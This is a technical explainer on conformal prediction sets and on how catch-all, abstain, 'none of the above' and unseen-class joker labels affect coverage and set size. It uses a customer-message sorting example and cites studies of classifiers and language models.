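# Abstain and "none of the above" options in conformal prediction sets

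## Prediction sets and the three meanings of an extra option

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that replaces a model's single answer with a prediction set, a list of candidate answers that contains the true one at a rate the user chooses. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, credit its invention between 1996 and 1999 to Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman, Craig Saunders and Vladimir Vapnik. The method uses an existing model and assumes nothing about how that model works. Some systems add a null label to the set, meaning any option that names no ordinary answer, such as "none of these", "everything else", "I don't know" or "ask a person".

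Suppose a company uses a classifier to sort customer messages into four categories: billing, delivery, returns and technical support. A journalist then writes to ask for an interview. The message belongs in none of the categories, but the classifier's four probabilities must still add up to one, so it might output 0.41 for billing, 0.30 for technical support, 0.17 for delivery and 0.12 for returns. A prediction set made of these labels will be wrong whatever its size, because none of the four is correct.

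### How the method builds a set

The most common version is split conformal prediction, which divides the labelled data into a training part and a calibration set. The model learns only from the training part, because it would fit examples it had trained on better than new ones, and its errors on them would make it look more reliable than it is. Say the company has 99 calibration messages, each labelled with a category by a staff member, and accepts a miss rate of at most 10% (the target error rate, alpha = 0.1). The procedure has three steps.

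1. Score the true label of every calibration message. A common score is one minus the probability that the model gave to the true label, so a high score marks a message on which the model did badly.
2. Sort the scores and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − alpha), rounded up, where n is the number of calibration examples. Here that is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score.
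3. For a new message, compute the score of every label as if it were the true one, and keep each label whose score is at or below the threshold.

If the 90th smallest score is 0.80, a label enters the set when the model gives it a probability of at least 0.20. "The app crashes when I log in" might get 0.96 for technical support, so its set is a singleton, meaning it has exactly one label. "You charged me twice for the shoes I sent back" might get 0.55 for billing and 0.38 for returns, so its set has both. The journalist's message gets billing and technical support. Both labels are wrong, but nothing about the set distinguishes it from the sensible two-label set for the message about the shoes.

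The 90% comes from ranking the score of the new message's true label together with the 99 calibration scores. If the new message is no different in kind from the calibration messages, its true label's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. The prediction set includes the true label when that score takes one of the 90 lowest places, which has a 90% chance of happening. Ties between scores can only raise this chance. The probability that the prediction set contains the true label is called the coverage.

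The coverage guarantee doesn't depend on the model's quality, but a poor model produces larger sets. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that if the scores are pure noise, the set is a random sample of the labels, just large enough to reach the target coverage. Returning all four labels every time would also reach any target, which is the trivial case in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025). Coverage alone is therefore a poor reason to prefer one method to another, and the size of the sets matters a great deal.

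The size of the sets depends largely on the score. The simple score in step 1 gives the smallest sets on average, but Angelopoulos and Bates warn that it tends to miss the true label too often on hard groups of cases and too seldom on easy ones. They describe an alternative, adaptive prediction sets, whose score is the sum of the probabilities from the most likely label down to the true one. The number of calibration examples also matters. At an alpha of 0.1, the method needs at least nine to exclude any label. With only eight, step 2 calls for the ninth smallest of eight scores, so *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) sets the threshold to infinity, and every label enters the set.

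"No different in kind" means that the calibration and test examples are exchangeable, that is, reordering them in any way does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable. Draws without replacement from a finite pile of messages are too, even though they are not independent. The assumption fails if the company calibrates in spring and a postal strike in summer fills the inbox with delivery complaints. It also fails for the journalist's interview request if staff threw out every calibration message that fitted no category, because no message like it could then have been among the 99.

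The coverage guarantee can fail even when the data are exchangeable. In an exercise by Angelopoulos and colleagues, an analyst compares two models by their error on the calibration examples, keeps the better one, and uses the threshold from those same examples. Coverage may then drop below the target because the examples that set the threshold were also used to choose the model.

### What the 90% leaves open

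The guarantee is an average over both new messages and draws of the calibration set, but a company usually calibrates only once. For independent draws without tied scores, Angelopoulos and colleagues give the exact distribution of the long-run coverage from one calibration set. With 99 examples and alpha = 0.1, it is a Beta distribution with parameters 90 and 10, which has a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. A company that made no mistakes could still draw an unlucky sample and have 85% coverage for as long as it keeps that threshold. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend roughly 1,000 calibration examples, which typically give coverage between 88% and 92%.

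Coverage averaged over all messages can hide a complete failure on one group. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a population with 90% of people in group A and 10% in group B. Sets that always contain the true label for group A and never for group B have 90% coverage. In the inbox, group B could be the customers who write about returns. If they send one message in ten, the sets could miss the true label for all of their messages and the guarantee would still hold.

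A remedy for categories is to calibrate each one separately, so that "returns" gets its own threshold from the calibration messages about returns. The minimum of nine examples then applies to each category, and any category with fewer gets an infinite threshold and is included in every prediction set.

Coverage is harder to guarantee for single cases. A customer would presumably like 90% coverage for messages exactly like their own, which statisticians call conditional coverage. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, when inputs vary continuously, no useful method can guarantee this for every possible distribution of the data. Any method that did would have to include each label, for every input, with probability at least 90%. A method that ignored the data, returning the full list of labels with probability 90% and an empty list otherwise, would do as well. The proof adds a tiny spike to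 the distribution at a single input, where the label follows a different pattern. A finite sample would almost certainly miss the spike, so a method that must also achieve 90% coverage there has to allow for any label at any input.

*Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) covers ways to measure how far a method falls short of conditional coverage. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a simple check that groups test cases by the size of their prediction sets and finds the size with the lowest coverage. This check is especially important for anyone who plans to act on singletons and abstain on the rest, because a 90% guarantee across all sets does not mean that sets with one label are right 90% of the time.

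### The older reject option

Well before conformal prediction, engineers let classifiers decline to answer hard cases. C. K. Chow laid out the theory in 1957 and, in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), described an optimum rejection rule and the tradeoff between errors and rejections. As Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues state it in *Classification with Reject Option* (2025), Chow's rule is to decline whenever the top probability falls below a threshold. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.3 for declining, the threshold is 0.7.

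Character recognition was an early use of rejection. *Reject Mechanisms for Massively Parallel Neural Network Character Recognition Systems* (Garris and Wilson, 1992) compares two ways of rejecting characters in a system at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), separates two reasons to decline. In ambiguity rejection, the model cannot tell the labels apart in some region of the data, as with the customer charged twice for returned shoes. In novelty rejection, the input is too unlike anything in the training data, as with the journalist. Chow's rule uses only the top probability, so it would reject the journalist's request at 0.41 but accept it if the model happened to give a wrong label a high probability.

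A classifier can also decline only in part. Ha (1997) studied class-selective rejection, which rules out only the least likely classes and trades the error rate against the average number of classes it keeps. This is very close to a prediction set, and Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues explicitly describe returning a set as rejecting every label outside it.

### Three things an extra option can mean

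A fifth option, "none of these", would be a natural addition to the message sorter for the journalist, but it could mean any of three different things. One can tell which is meant by checking whether the option ever appears as the true label in the calibration set, and whether it could.

A *catch-all label* is true when none of the other labels is. The company adds the category "other", and staff assign it to interview requests, job applications and spam. Like any ordinary label, "other" then has a probability and a score, and it can be the true label of a calibration message. If the journalist writes and the prediction set leaves out "other", the set is a miss. "Other" is probably harder to learn than "billing", because its messages have little in common and a new one may not resemble any earlier one.

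Some catch-all labels cover everything outside the prediction set itself, rather than everything outside the company's list of categories. With such a label, {billing, everything else} means "billing, or any label not shown". This set is always correct, so a coverage guarantee for it is useless.

An *abstain label* is an action, so it is neither true nor false. If the sorter returns "ask a person" for the interview request, it makes a deferral, and a staff member reads the message and decides where it goes. No message has "ask a person" as its category. Hendrickx and colleagues and Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues both build this into their definitions by adding a rejection symbol to the model's possible outputs but not to the answers the predictor chooses among. An abstention can therefore be judged only by whether it was worth the staff time, given the harm of sending a message to the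 wrong desk.

Coverage is a poor measure of a system that can abstain. Judging such a system requires both the answer rate, which is the share of cases it answers, and the error rate among those cases. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a medical model that offers a diagnosis only when it will be 95% accurate and otherwise replies "I don't know". The three steps of split conformal prediction do not guarantee that accuracy. Accuracy among answered cases need not rise steadily as the model answers fewer of them, and the threshold needs a different kind of calibration.

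The remaining possibility is an *offered option that is never correct*. Suppose the company replaces its classifier with a language model and gives it each message as a multiple-choice question with six options: the four categories, "I don't know" and "none of the above". Each of the 99 calibration messages still has one of the four categories as its true label, so the two added options don't function as an abstain label or a catch-all label, despite their names. They take up some of the model's probability and can pass the threshold and enlarge the set, but including them never makes a set contain the true label.

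No calibration message was labeled "none of the above", so the calibration offers no evidence that the option's presence in such a set means the message is unusual, though it may mean that. If staff add messages that fit no category and label them "none of the above", the same option becomes a catch-all label.

### Two uses of the word "coverage"

"Coverage" has different meanings in conformal prediction and selective prediction. In conformal prediction, it is the probability that the set contains the true label. In selective prediction, which includes much recent work on models that abstain, it is the answer rate. For example, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) reports accuracy "across coverage levels", meaning accuracy at different answer rates.

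If the message sorter answers 60 messages out of 100 and gets 57 of them right, a paper on selective prediction will report its coverage as 60%. The error rate on answered messages is 5%. Neither figure measures how often a prediction set would have contained the true category. Raising one kind of coverage can lower the other. A company that answers only when the prediction set contains a single category will usually answer fewer messages if it raises the coverage of its sets from 90% to 99%, because the sets get longer.

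## How an extra option changes coverage and set size

Suppose that 5% of the company's messages fit none of its four categories. A sorter that can return only those categories misses every one of these messages, so it has to do better than 90% on the rest. A proof in *MiRD* (2026), a method for open-ended question answering, splits the miss rate in the same way:

miss rate = (share unlisted × 1) + (share listed × miss rate among listed)

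To keep total misses at 10%, the sorter must cover 94.7% of the messages that do have a category, which takes larger sets. If 12% of messages fitted no category, coverage could not exceed 88% even with all four labels in every set.

### Relabelling the unlisted cases

A catch-all label removes this ceiling. Staff mark every calibration message that fits no category as "none of these", and the company runs split conformal prediction as before. Because staff apply the same rule to every message, the messages stay exchangeable and the guarantee holds for the new labels. A robot planner with a fifth option for actions missing from its list uses the same approach.

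The coverage guarantee now applies to the relabelled true label, which is less informative than the original. If the journalist's message gets the set {billing, none of these}, the set counts as correct even though it doesn't identify the message as an interview request.

The new label adds an entry to each set that includes it, but it can also make sets smaller. If it enters the set for 90% of the unlisted messages, the sorter needs to cover only 90% of the listed ones instead of 94.7%, so the threshold can be stricter and exclude some wrong categories. Which effect is larger depends on how well the classifier recognises unlisted messages.

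Overall coverage will not show whether the classifier is bad at recognizing messages that need "none of these". Suppose 5% of messages need that label but their sets never include it, while the sets for the other messages have 94.7% coverage. Overall coverage is then 0.95 × 94.7% + 0.05 × 0%, or 90%. The company has calibrated correctly and met its target, but its coverage is the same as it would have been without the label.

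Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov (2026), in *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening*, give the general relation for a common and a rare class, which follows from the fact that overall coverage is a weighted average:

shortfall of the rare class = (share of common class ÷ share of rare class) × surplus of the common class

When 95% of messages are listed and 5% are unlisted, the ratio of listed to unlisted messages is 19 to 1. Each percentage point of coverage above 90% among the listed messages therefore lowers coverage among the unlisted ones by 19 points, and a surplus of about 4.7 points reduces it to zero.

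The experiments measured the effect on four drug-screening datasets, each with two classes. They used a random forest classifier and a target coverage of 90%, and the results were averaged over ten random splits of the data.

| What the model predicts | Share of rare class | Rare-class coverage, shared threshold | Rare-class coverage, own threshold | Mean set size, shared → own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
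| Enzyme inhibition | 46% | 89.4% | 89.3% | 1.23 → 1.23 |
| Crossing the blood-brain barrier | 23% | 64.8% | 90.3% | 1.05 → 1.26 |
| Cellular stress response | 16% | 38.9% | 89.4% | 1.12 → 1.49 |
| Toxicity in clinical trials | 8% | 4.2% | 94.6% | 0.99 → 1.75 |

A class falls short of 90% coverage when it is both rare and hard to recognise, because the common class supplies most of the calibration scores and pulls the threshold down to a level that suits the common class. By the same formula, a rare class that the model recognises easily would end up with more than 90%. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) describes the same pattern in skin images, where ordinary moles had too much coverage and melanoma too little while the overall guarantee held.

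Unlike the members of these ordinary classes, the members of "none of these" have nothing in common, and at 5% the class is rarer than any in the table.

### A separate threshold for the null label

Calibrating "none of these" only on messages that fit no listed category fixes this problem. At alpha = 0.1, the prediction set then includes that label for at least 90% of such messages, regardless of coverage on billing questions.

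This requires data that a company may not have. The unlisted messages also need at least nine calibration examples. *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026) gives the general minimum as 1/alpha − 1. The company's 99 calibration messages would include about five unlisted ones, fewer than nine, so "none of these" would go into every set. The sets would then always cover the unlisted messages, but staff would soon learn to ignore the option.

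Nine examples give a finite but unreliable threshold, equal to the highest of the nine scores. If the draws are independent and have no ties, the long-run coverage of unlisted messages follows a Beta distribution with parameters 9 and 1. Its mean is 90%, but its standard deviation is 9 percentage points, and about 13% of companies with nine examples would have coverage below 80%. To collect 99 unlisted examples, staff would have to label roughly 2,000 messages.

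They could save some of that work by searching the archive for unlisted messages, because a separate threshold requires only that the unlisted calibration messages be exchangeable with future unlisted ones. A folder of old job applications wouldn't work, because it contains no spam or messages from journalists.

Larger sets are the other cost. Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov call the increase modest, which is fair for the blood-brain barrier data but not for toxicity in clinical trials. There are only two labels, so a mean set size of 1.75 means that at least three-quarters of the sets contained both of them and therefore told the chemist nothing. (The 94.6% in that row is also a rough figure, since each test set had only about 28 toxic compounds.)

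Several methods are designed to work with fewer examples. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (2023) groups similar classes and calibrates each group together. A class with too few examples to be grouped gets the threshold computed from all the data, which brings back the original problem for a catch-all label.

Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Predicted Class Correction*, go further and set thresholds for classes with no calibration examples. They predict how far each class's threshold should differ from the shared one, using the classifier's own weights, which indicate how crowded the class is by similar classes. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, this raised coverage of the worst-covered class without calibration data by 5.8 percentage points at the same average set size, which was 42% of the gain available to a method that could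 look at the test labels. The gain is likely to be smaller for "none of these", because its cases don't form a compact group among the other classes. The method also requires a classifier that already has the class as an output. If the training data contain no unlisted cases either, the problem becomes the one addressed by the joker symbol, a null label for classes that have never appeared.

Octadion and colleagues also found that with fewer than about 35 test examples per class, even the method that used the test labels showed no improvement in worst-class coverage. By that standard, a company where 5% of messages are unlisted needs about 700 test messages, which would include about 35 unlisted ones, before it can tell whether its separate threshold has helped.

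### An abstain label that counts as correct

"Ask a person" is never a message's true category, so the company must decide how to score a set that contains it. It could count every such set as correct, since a member of staff will read the message and probably get it right. Under that rule, a sorter that abstains on every message has 100% coverage, and one that abstains on a random nine messages in ten has 90% coverage even if it is wrong on all the others.

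A coverage guarantee of this kind limits only how many messages, out of all those received, get a wrong answer. With alpha = 0.1, that is at most 10 in 100 on average. If the sorter answers 40 of the 100 and all 10 errors are among them, a quarter of its answers are wrong. In general,

error among answered cases ≤ alpha ÷ answer rate

The bound follows from the definition of conditional probability. The error rate among answered cases is the probability of answering wrongly divided by the probability of answering, and the guarantee caps the numerator at alpha. With alpha at 0.1, the bound is 50% at an answer rate of 0.2 and reaches 100% at an answer rate of 0.1. A company that wanted at most 5% errors among its answers at an answer rate of 0.4 would have to set alpha to 0.02. However, a stricter alpha usually lowers the answer rate, so the company would then have to recalculate the bound.

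*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) treats the total risk over all deployed predictions and the risk per deployed prediction as separate targets. The total is the right measure for a manager who pays for each misdirected message, but a customer who has just received an automatic reply would care about the risk per deployed prediction, which *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) calls the selective risk. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) directly targets the risk among accepted cases, with one threshold for accepting a case and another for the size of its set.

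The same bound applies to a company that uses ordinary prediction sets, answers only when the set is a singleton and hands over everything else. Every wrong singleton is a miss, so wrong singletons can make up at most alpha of all messages. Their share will usually be below this bound because some longer sets also miss the true label.

*Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) reports results for the language models Qwen and Jais on medical exam questions at alpha = 0.1. After the probabilities were rescaled, 23% of Qwen's sets for English questions were singletons, and 13.3% of those singletons were wrong. This error rate is above alpha but far below the bound, which is 43% when 23% of questions are answered.

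The excess over 10% arises because sets that contain every option cannot miss, like abstentions that count as correct, so all the misses fall on the other sets. A quarter of Qwen's English sets contained every option, and the rest missed about 13% of the time on average. In Arabic, 40% of the sets contained every option, and the rest missed about 17% of the time on average. The Arabic singletons did worse, with 21.9% wrong. Without rescaling, the singletons were wrong in 16.2% of cases in English and 29.2% in Arabic. Jais produced singletons for only 1% of the English questions and 0.2% of the Arabic ones, so a clinic that acted only on its singletons would send nearly every question to a doctor.

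Singletons are sometimes more reliable than this. In an early test of LLaMA-13B, *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering* (Kumar, Lu and colleagues, 2023) found that sets with one answer were right close to 90% of the time in most subjects.

The error rate among answered cases can also be acceptable overall but high for a rare class. In the blood-brain barrier data, Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov counted singletons as answers and two-label sets as abstentions. With a shared threshold, the model answered for 95% of compounds and was right on 89.7% of those. For the rare class, it answered for 84% of compounds and was right on only 58.4% of those. Using a separate threshold for each class raised the rare-class accuracy to 88.8%.

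They also compared the methods with a points system that gave 1 point for a correct answer and deducted 5 for a wrong one and 0.5 for each laboratory test after an abstention. Over 1,000 rare-class compounds, a model that never abstained lost 1,496 points. Abstaining with the shared threshold hardly helped, and the model still lost 1,337 points because it abstained on the wrong compounds. With separate thresholds, it gained 220. The point values are invented, but separate thresholds scored higher for every combination they tried, with penalties from 1 to 50 points for a wrong answer and from 0.2 to 2 for a laboratory test.

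### An option that is never correct

In the remaining case, the language model's options include "I don't know" and "none of the above", although every message belongs to one of the four categories. If the four categories' scores and the threshold stayed fixed, coverage would not change, and the average set size would rise by the share of sets that contain "I don't know" plus the share that contain "none of the above".

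The probabilities must add up to one, so any probability given to the extra options leaves less for the original categories. Calibrating with the longer list also produces a different threshold. The sets can therefore change in ways that the simple argument leaves out.

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2024) tried this with 17 open-weight models in *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification*. They used 10,000 multiple-choice questions for each of five tasks, such as reading comprehension and choosing a reply in a dialogue. They added "I don't know" and "None of the above" to every question as options that were never correct. Half of the questions were used for calibration, with alpha set to 0.1.

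The models almost never chose the added options. Averaged over the five tasks, "I don't know" was the top answer for between 0.02% and 2.52% of questions, depending on the model, and "None of the above" for between 0% and 1.07%. The sets still grew for 12 of the 17 models. For Yi-34B, the most accurate, the average set size rose from 1.61 to 1.93. Yi-6B had the largest increase, from 1.89 to 2.36, even though it chose an added option for less than 3% of questions. An option can enter a set without being the top answer, and the new threshold may also have let in more of the ordinary answers.

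For the other five models, all of them weak, the sets became smaller. MPT-7B, which answered only 27% of the questions correctly, went from 3.74 options to 3.57. Ties are a likely cause. Ye and colleagues averaged their results over two scores, one of them the running total used by adaptive prediction sets. With only four options, a true answer ranked last always scores exactly 1. If that happens in more than 10% of the calibration questions, as it must when a model is close to guessing, the threshold is 1 and every set contains all four options. Two extra options at the bottom of the ranking take a little of the probability, so the last real answer scores slightly less than 1 and the threshold can exclude some options again. The smaller sets would then result from how this score is calculated, not from the model becoming more certain.

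Ye and colleagues concluded that the added options let them measure uncertainty more accurately. Without the options, Llama-2-70B, DeepSeek-67B and Yi-6B all had an average set size of 1.89. With them, Yi-6B averaged 2.36, while the other two averaged 2.16 and 2.15. The conclusion is debatable because a model that assigns a lot of probability to "I don't know" gets larger sets even if it can easily tell the real answers apart. The comparison therefore mixes uncertainty about the answer with a tendency to favor certain phrases.

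### How often newer models pick such options

The 2024 finding that models hardly ever choose an option of this kind no longer holds in general. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT models on 194 questions drawn from Arctic research, each with the option "I abstain from answering". When the correct answer was on the list, two of the ChatGPT models abstained in at most 0.2% of cases, the Gemini models in about 6%, the Claude models in 36% to 48%, and ChatGPT Astra in 63%.

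The figures from Wilcox and colleagues suggest how large the effect could now be, although they did not build prediction sets. With the simple score, every non-empty set contains the most probable option. If a model's probabilities matched ChatGPT Astra's choices, "I abstain from answering" would be in at least 63% of its non-empty sets, a much larger share than the measurements by Ye and colleagues would suggest. But *CARTE* (2026), a test of knowledge about France, found that most of the competitive models it ran locally rarely picked "Je ne sais pas" ("I don't know").

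The important figure for a catch-all label is how often a model picks it when it is the right answer. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct answer with "None of the above" in a standard knowledge test and ran 28 models. DeepSeek-V3's score fell from 90.8% to 65.7% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 90.1% to 60.3%. When the phrase replaced a wrong answer, scores stayed close to normal.

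Questions about videos have been harder still. *When No Answer Is Correct* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro chose "None of the above" in 60.6% of the cases where that was the right answer, the best result in the study. Most of the open-weight models chose it in fewer than a quarter of those cases. The wrong answers together had far more probability than "None of the above". *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports a rate of 3.2% for the small model Qwen2.5-7B on one set of questions, where the model preferred the names of well-known people and places.

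These results suggest that the catch-all label's hidden failure could realistically occur in language models. If "none of these" has a low probability even when it is true, a shared threshold will leave it out of the prediction set. A separate threshold would have to be so lenient that it would also admit the option to many sets where it doesn't belong.

Later models have done much better on some tasks. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed et al., 2026) removed the correct answer from 40% of its questions about long passages and added "none of these" as an option to every question. Gemini 3.8 Flash picked a wrong answer for only 10% of the questions where the correct answer had been removed, but it chose "none of these" for 18% of the questions where it remained. Across the eleven models tested, the first figure was as high as 56% and the second ranged from 9% to 27%.

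The Arctic questions gave a much weaker result. When Wilcox and colleagues replaced the correct answer with a wrong one, abstentions rose by only 5 percentage points on average, and the rise was statistically significant for just two of the eight models, Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra. The results probably differ because a model given a passage can check each option against it, while the Arctic questions had to be answered from memory. The wording also differed, since choosing "none of these" is a claim about the options, while a model can abstain just because it is unsure.

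How often a model selects "none of the above" also depends heavily on the other choices. Munot (2026), in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, tested three "decision models", which return a probability for each choice and no text. When "none of the above" was the right answer and the other choices were drawn at random from elsewhere in the data, the models selected it in 93% to 100% of cases. They selected it in only 7% to 37% of legal cases where the other choices were articles of the European Convention on Human Rights that might plausibly have applied. A company that calibrated its catch-all label on obvious spam would therefore get a threshold far too strict for messages that almost fit a category.

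### Why the option must be present during calibration

Adding an option after calibration can break the coverage guarantee even if no set ever contains that option. Suppose the company has calibrated its sorter with four categories, and a label enters the set when its probability is at least 0.45. A delivery complaint has 0.50 for "delivery", so its set contains the correct label. The company then adds "none of the above", which takes 20% of each category's probability, so "delivery" falls to 0.40 and drops out of the set.

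Every other true label that had a probability between 0.45 and 0.5625 also drops out of its set, because 0.5625 × 0.8 = 0.45. If 8% of messages have true labels in that range, coverage falls from 90% to 82%. If the option had been on the list during calibration, the threshold would have been 0.36, and "delivery" would have stayed in the set.

Removing an option after calibration has the opposite effect. With the threshold at 0.36, a wrong category whose probability was 0.30 with the option rises to 0.375 without it and enters the set. Coverage still holds in this case, but the sets get larger for no benefit.

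Multiplying the old threshold by 0.8 can replace a new calibration only if the option lowers every label's probability by the same proportion on every message, and models do not behave so regularly. Munot removed the most probable correct choice from lists with several correct ones and compared the probability of the next correct choice with the value that simple rescaling predicts. For the model Jev on questions about Wikipedia passages, rescaling predicted 0.80 on average and the model gave 0.67. For GPT-6 Luna Decisions on the legal cases, the prediction was 0.59 and the result 0.68. *Second Guess* (2026) makes use of this instability by asking a question twice, the second time with "I don't know" as a fifth option, and treating any change in the answer as a sign of uncertainty.

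The wording of the extra option also has to stay the same between calibration and testing. Tam and colleagues found that a small Llama model got 32% of questions right when the correct option read "None of the above" and 13% when it read "Answer not found". Differences in subject matter can also lower coverage. Kumar and colleagues calibrated on school computer science, tested on business ethics and got coverage of about 83% instead of 90%.

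The company can avoid this problem by adding the abstain label through a rule, such as "ask a person if the set has three or more labels". The label is then not among the options in the model's input, so the probabilities don't change and the underlying sets keep their coverage. The company can add or change such a rule without recalibrating the sets, but it has to measure the error among answered cases each time.

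## Covering classes that never appeared in the data

Staff can calibrate "none of these" only if they have examples of messages that fit no category. Suppose the company also wants to sort messages by product, and it sells thousands of products. Staff have labelled 999 messages by product, but many products do not appear in any of them. If a customer writes about one of the missing products, no prediction set can contain the true label. Staff cannot fix this by relabelling some messages as "new product", because a product stops being new as soon as one labelled message mentions it.

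In *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use one placeholder for all the classes missing from the data and a test to determine when a prediction set needs it. They had outlined this method, conformal Good-Turing classification, shortly before in *Conformal Classification with New Labels* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2025).

### How much coverage new classes cost

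Their first theorem gives the coverage of ordinary conformal sets when some classes are missing from the data. Let n be the number of labelled examples and p_new the probability that the next case belongs to a class with no example among them. If the data are exchangeable and no scores are tied, then

1 − alpha − p_new ≤ coverage ≤ the smaller of 1 − alpha + 1/(n + 1) and 1 − p_new

If 6% of messages concern new products and alpha is 0.1, coverage lies between 84% and about 90%. It stays at about 90% if the new-product messages are so odd that the method would have missed them even with their labels on the list, and drops to 84% if the method would have covered all of them. In either case, misses on products that occur in the data make up at most 10% of all messages.

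Once p_new exceeds alpha, the coverage target cannot be met. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with a Dirichlet process, a standard model for data with an unlimited supply of classes. After n observations, the next one belongs to a new class with probability θ/(θ + n), where θ is called the concentration. Otherwise it repeats an existing class, with common classes more likely to recur. With a concentration of 100 and 100 observations, the probability of a new class is 100/200, so coverage cannot exceed 0.5 against a target of 0.9. Raising that limit to 0.9 would take 900 observations, and reducing the probability of a new class to 1% would take 9,900.

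### Testing whether a class is new

The placeholder, which Xie and colleagues call the joker, is a catch-all label for every class absent from the labelled data. When the true class is new, a set covers it only if it includes the joker. Putting the joker in every set would be safe but unhelpful, so the method needs evidence for leaving it out.

That evidence comes from classes with exactly one labelled example. Call these one-off classes, and let M1 be their number. Suppose the next message does concern a new product, and add it to the 999 labelled ones. Its product then occurs once among the 1,000 messages, and so does each of the M1 one-off products, which makes M1 + 1 messages that are the only one of their kind. Since the messages are exchangeable, each of the 1,000 was equally likely to come last. The chance that the last one would be one of a kind was therefore

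p = (M1 + 1)/(n + 1)

This is the simplest p-value for the hypothesis "this class is new". A test rejects a hypothesis when its p-value is at or below a chosen level, and the argument above shows why rejecting is safe here. Suppose we know the n + 1 messages but not their order, and m of them are the only message in their class. The last message then has a new class with probability m/(n + 1), and when it does, p also equals m/(n + 1). If m/(n + 1) is at or below the chosen level, the probability of rejecting the hypothesis when it is true is at most that level. If m/(n + 1) is above the level, the test does not reject the hypothesis when it is true. Xie and colleagues also prove that no valid, non-random p-value based only on how many classes occur once, twice and so on can be smaller.

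The formula is nearly the same as the Good-Turing estimate, M1/n, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. Biologists use it to estimate the chance that the next animal they catch will belong to a species they have not yet found. If each labelled message is taken out of the data in turn, its product is missing from the rest only when no other message is about that product. M1/n is therefore the share of labelled messages whose product would have been new. The 1s added in the p-value make the guarantee exact for a finite sample. Good and Turing were estimating the missing mass, which also matters for answers that a language model has not yet produced.

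Suppose 59 of the company's products are one-offs. The Good-Turing estimate is then 59/999, or 5.9%, and the p-value is 60/1,000, or 0.06. If the company accepts that at most 3% of all messages concern a new product and get a set without the joker, the test cannot reject, because 0.06 is above 0.03, so every set includes the joker. With only 19 one-offs, the p-value would be 0.02 and no set would include the joker. The result is the same for every message because the test doesn't use the message's content.

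### Using the content of the message

To get a different answer for each message, Xie and colleagues compare it with the one-offs. They first compute a familiarity score, which measures how closely an input resembles those from classes with at least two examples. The p-value becomes

p = (1 + number of one-off messages at least as familiar as the new one)/(n + 1)

A customer writes that the lid of a kettle won't close, and 11 of the 59 one-off messages are at least as familiar as this one. The p-value is 12/1,000, or 0.012, which is below 0.03, so the prediction set leaves out the joker. Another customer asks about the valve on a bicycle pump, and 47 one-off messages are at least as familiar. The p-value is now 48/1,000, or 0.048, which is above 0.03, so the set includes the joker.

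In their experiments, they computed the score with the local outlier factor, a standard method for finding unusual data points. They fitted it without the one-offs or the new input. If they had included either, the scores of the one-offs and of a genuinely new message would no longer be comparable, and the ranking argument would fail.

The guarantee is weaker than it may look for people who write about new products. A message about a new product is equally likely to rank in any of the 60 places for familiarity among the one-of-a-kind messages. The method omits the joker for the 30 most familiar places, so half of all new-product messages get a set without it. About 6% of messages concern new products, and half of that is the 3% the company agreed to.

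A better familiarity score doesn't change that half, but it reduces the number of messages about known products that get a joker they don't need. With a useless score, the joker would appear in about half of all sets, whatever the product. A perfect score would rate every message about a known product as more familiar than every one-off, so no known product would get a joker. The company could then also lower its limit from 3% to 0.1%, and only one new-product message in 60 would lack a joker.

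### Three kinds of set and three error budgets

A second test covers the opposite hypothesis, that the class has already appeared. Together the tests determine what the set contains:

- If the method can rule out a new class but not a known one, the set has ordinary labels only.
- If it can rule out a known class but not a new one, the set is the joker alone.
- In every other case, the set has the ordinary labels and the joker.

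This leaves three ways to miss the true label, and the company divides its alpha among them.

| Budget | The miss it pays for | What a larger budget buys |
|---|---|---|
| alpha_class | The class is known, but the ordinary labels leave it out | Fewer ordinary labels in each set |
| alpha_unseen | The class is new, but the set has no joker | Fewer jokers |
| alpha_seen | The class is known, but the set is the joker alone | More sets that are the joker alone |

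If the three budgets add up to alpha, the three probabilities of a miss add up to at most alpha, so coverage is at least 1 − alpha. The best choice is to allocate all of alpha to alpha_class if no new classes can occur, and to alpha_seen if every case is new.

For the company, alpha_seen is probably a waste. To rule out a known product, the second test must separately reject the possibility that the message's product has occurred once, twice, and so on for every count in the data, and the test divides alpha_seen among those counts. The shares that Xie and colleagues recommend give a count of four about 4.8%, or 0.00096 if alpha_seen is 0.02. With 999 examples, no p-value can be below 0.001, so if even one product has four or more messages, no set can contain only the joker. The company would do better to set alpha_seen to zero, keep 0.03 for alpha_unseen and use 0.07 for the ordinary labels.

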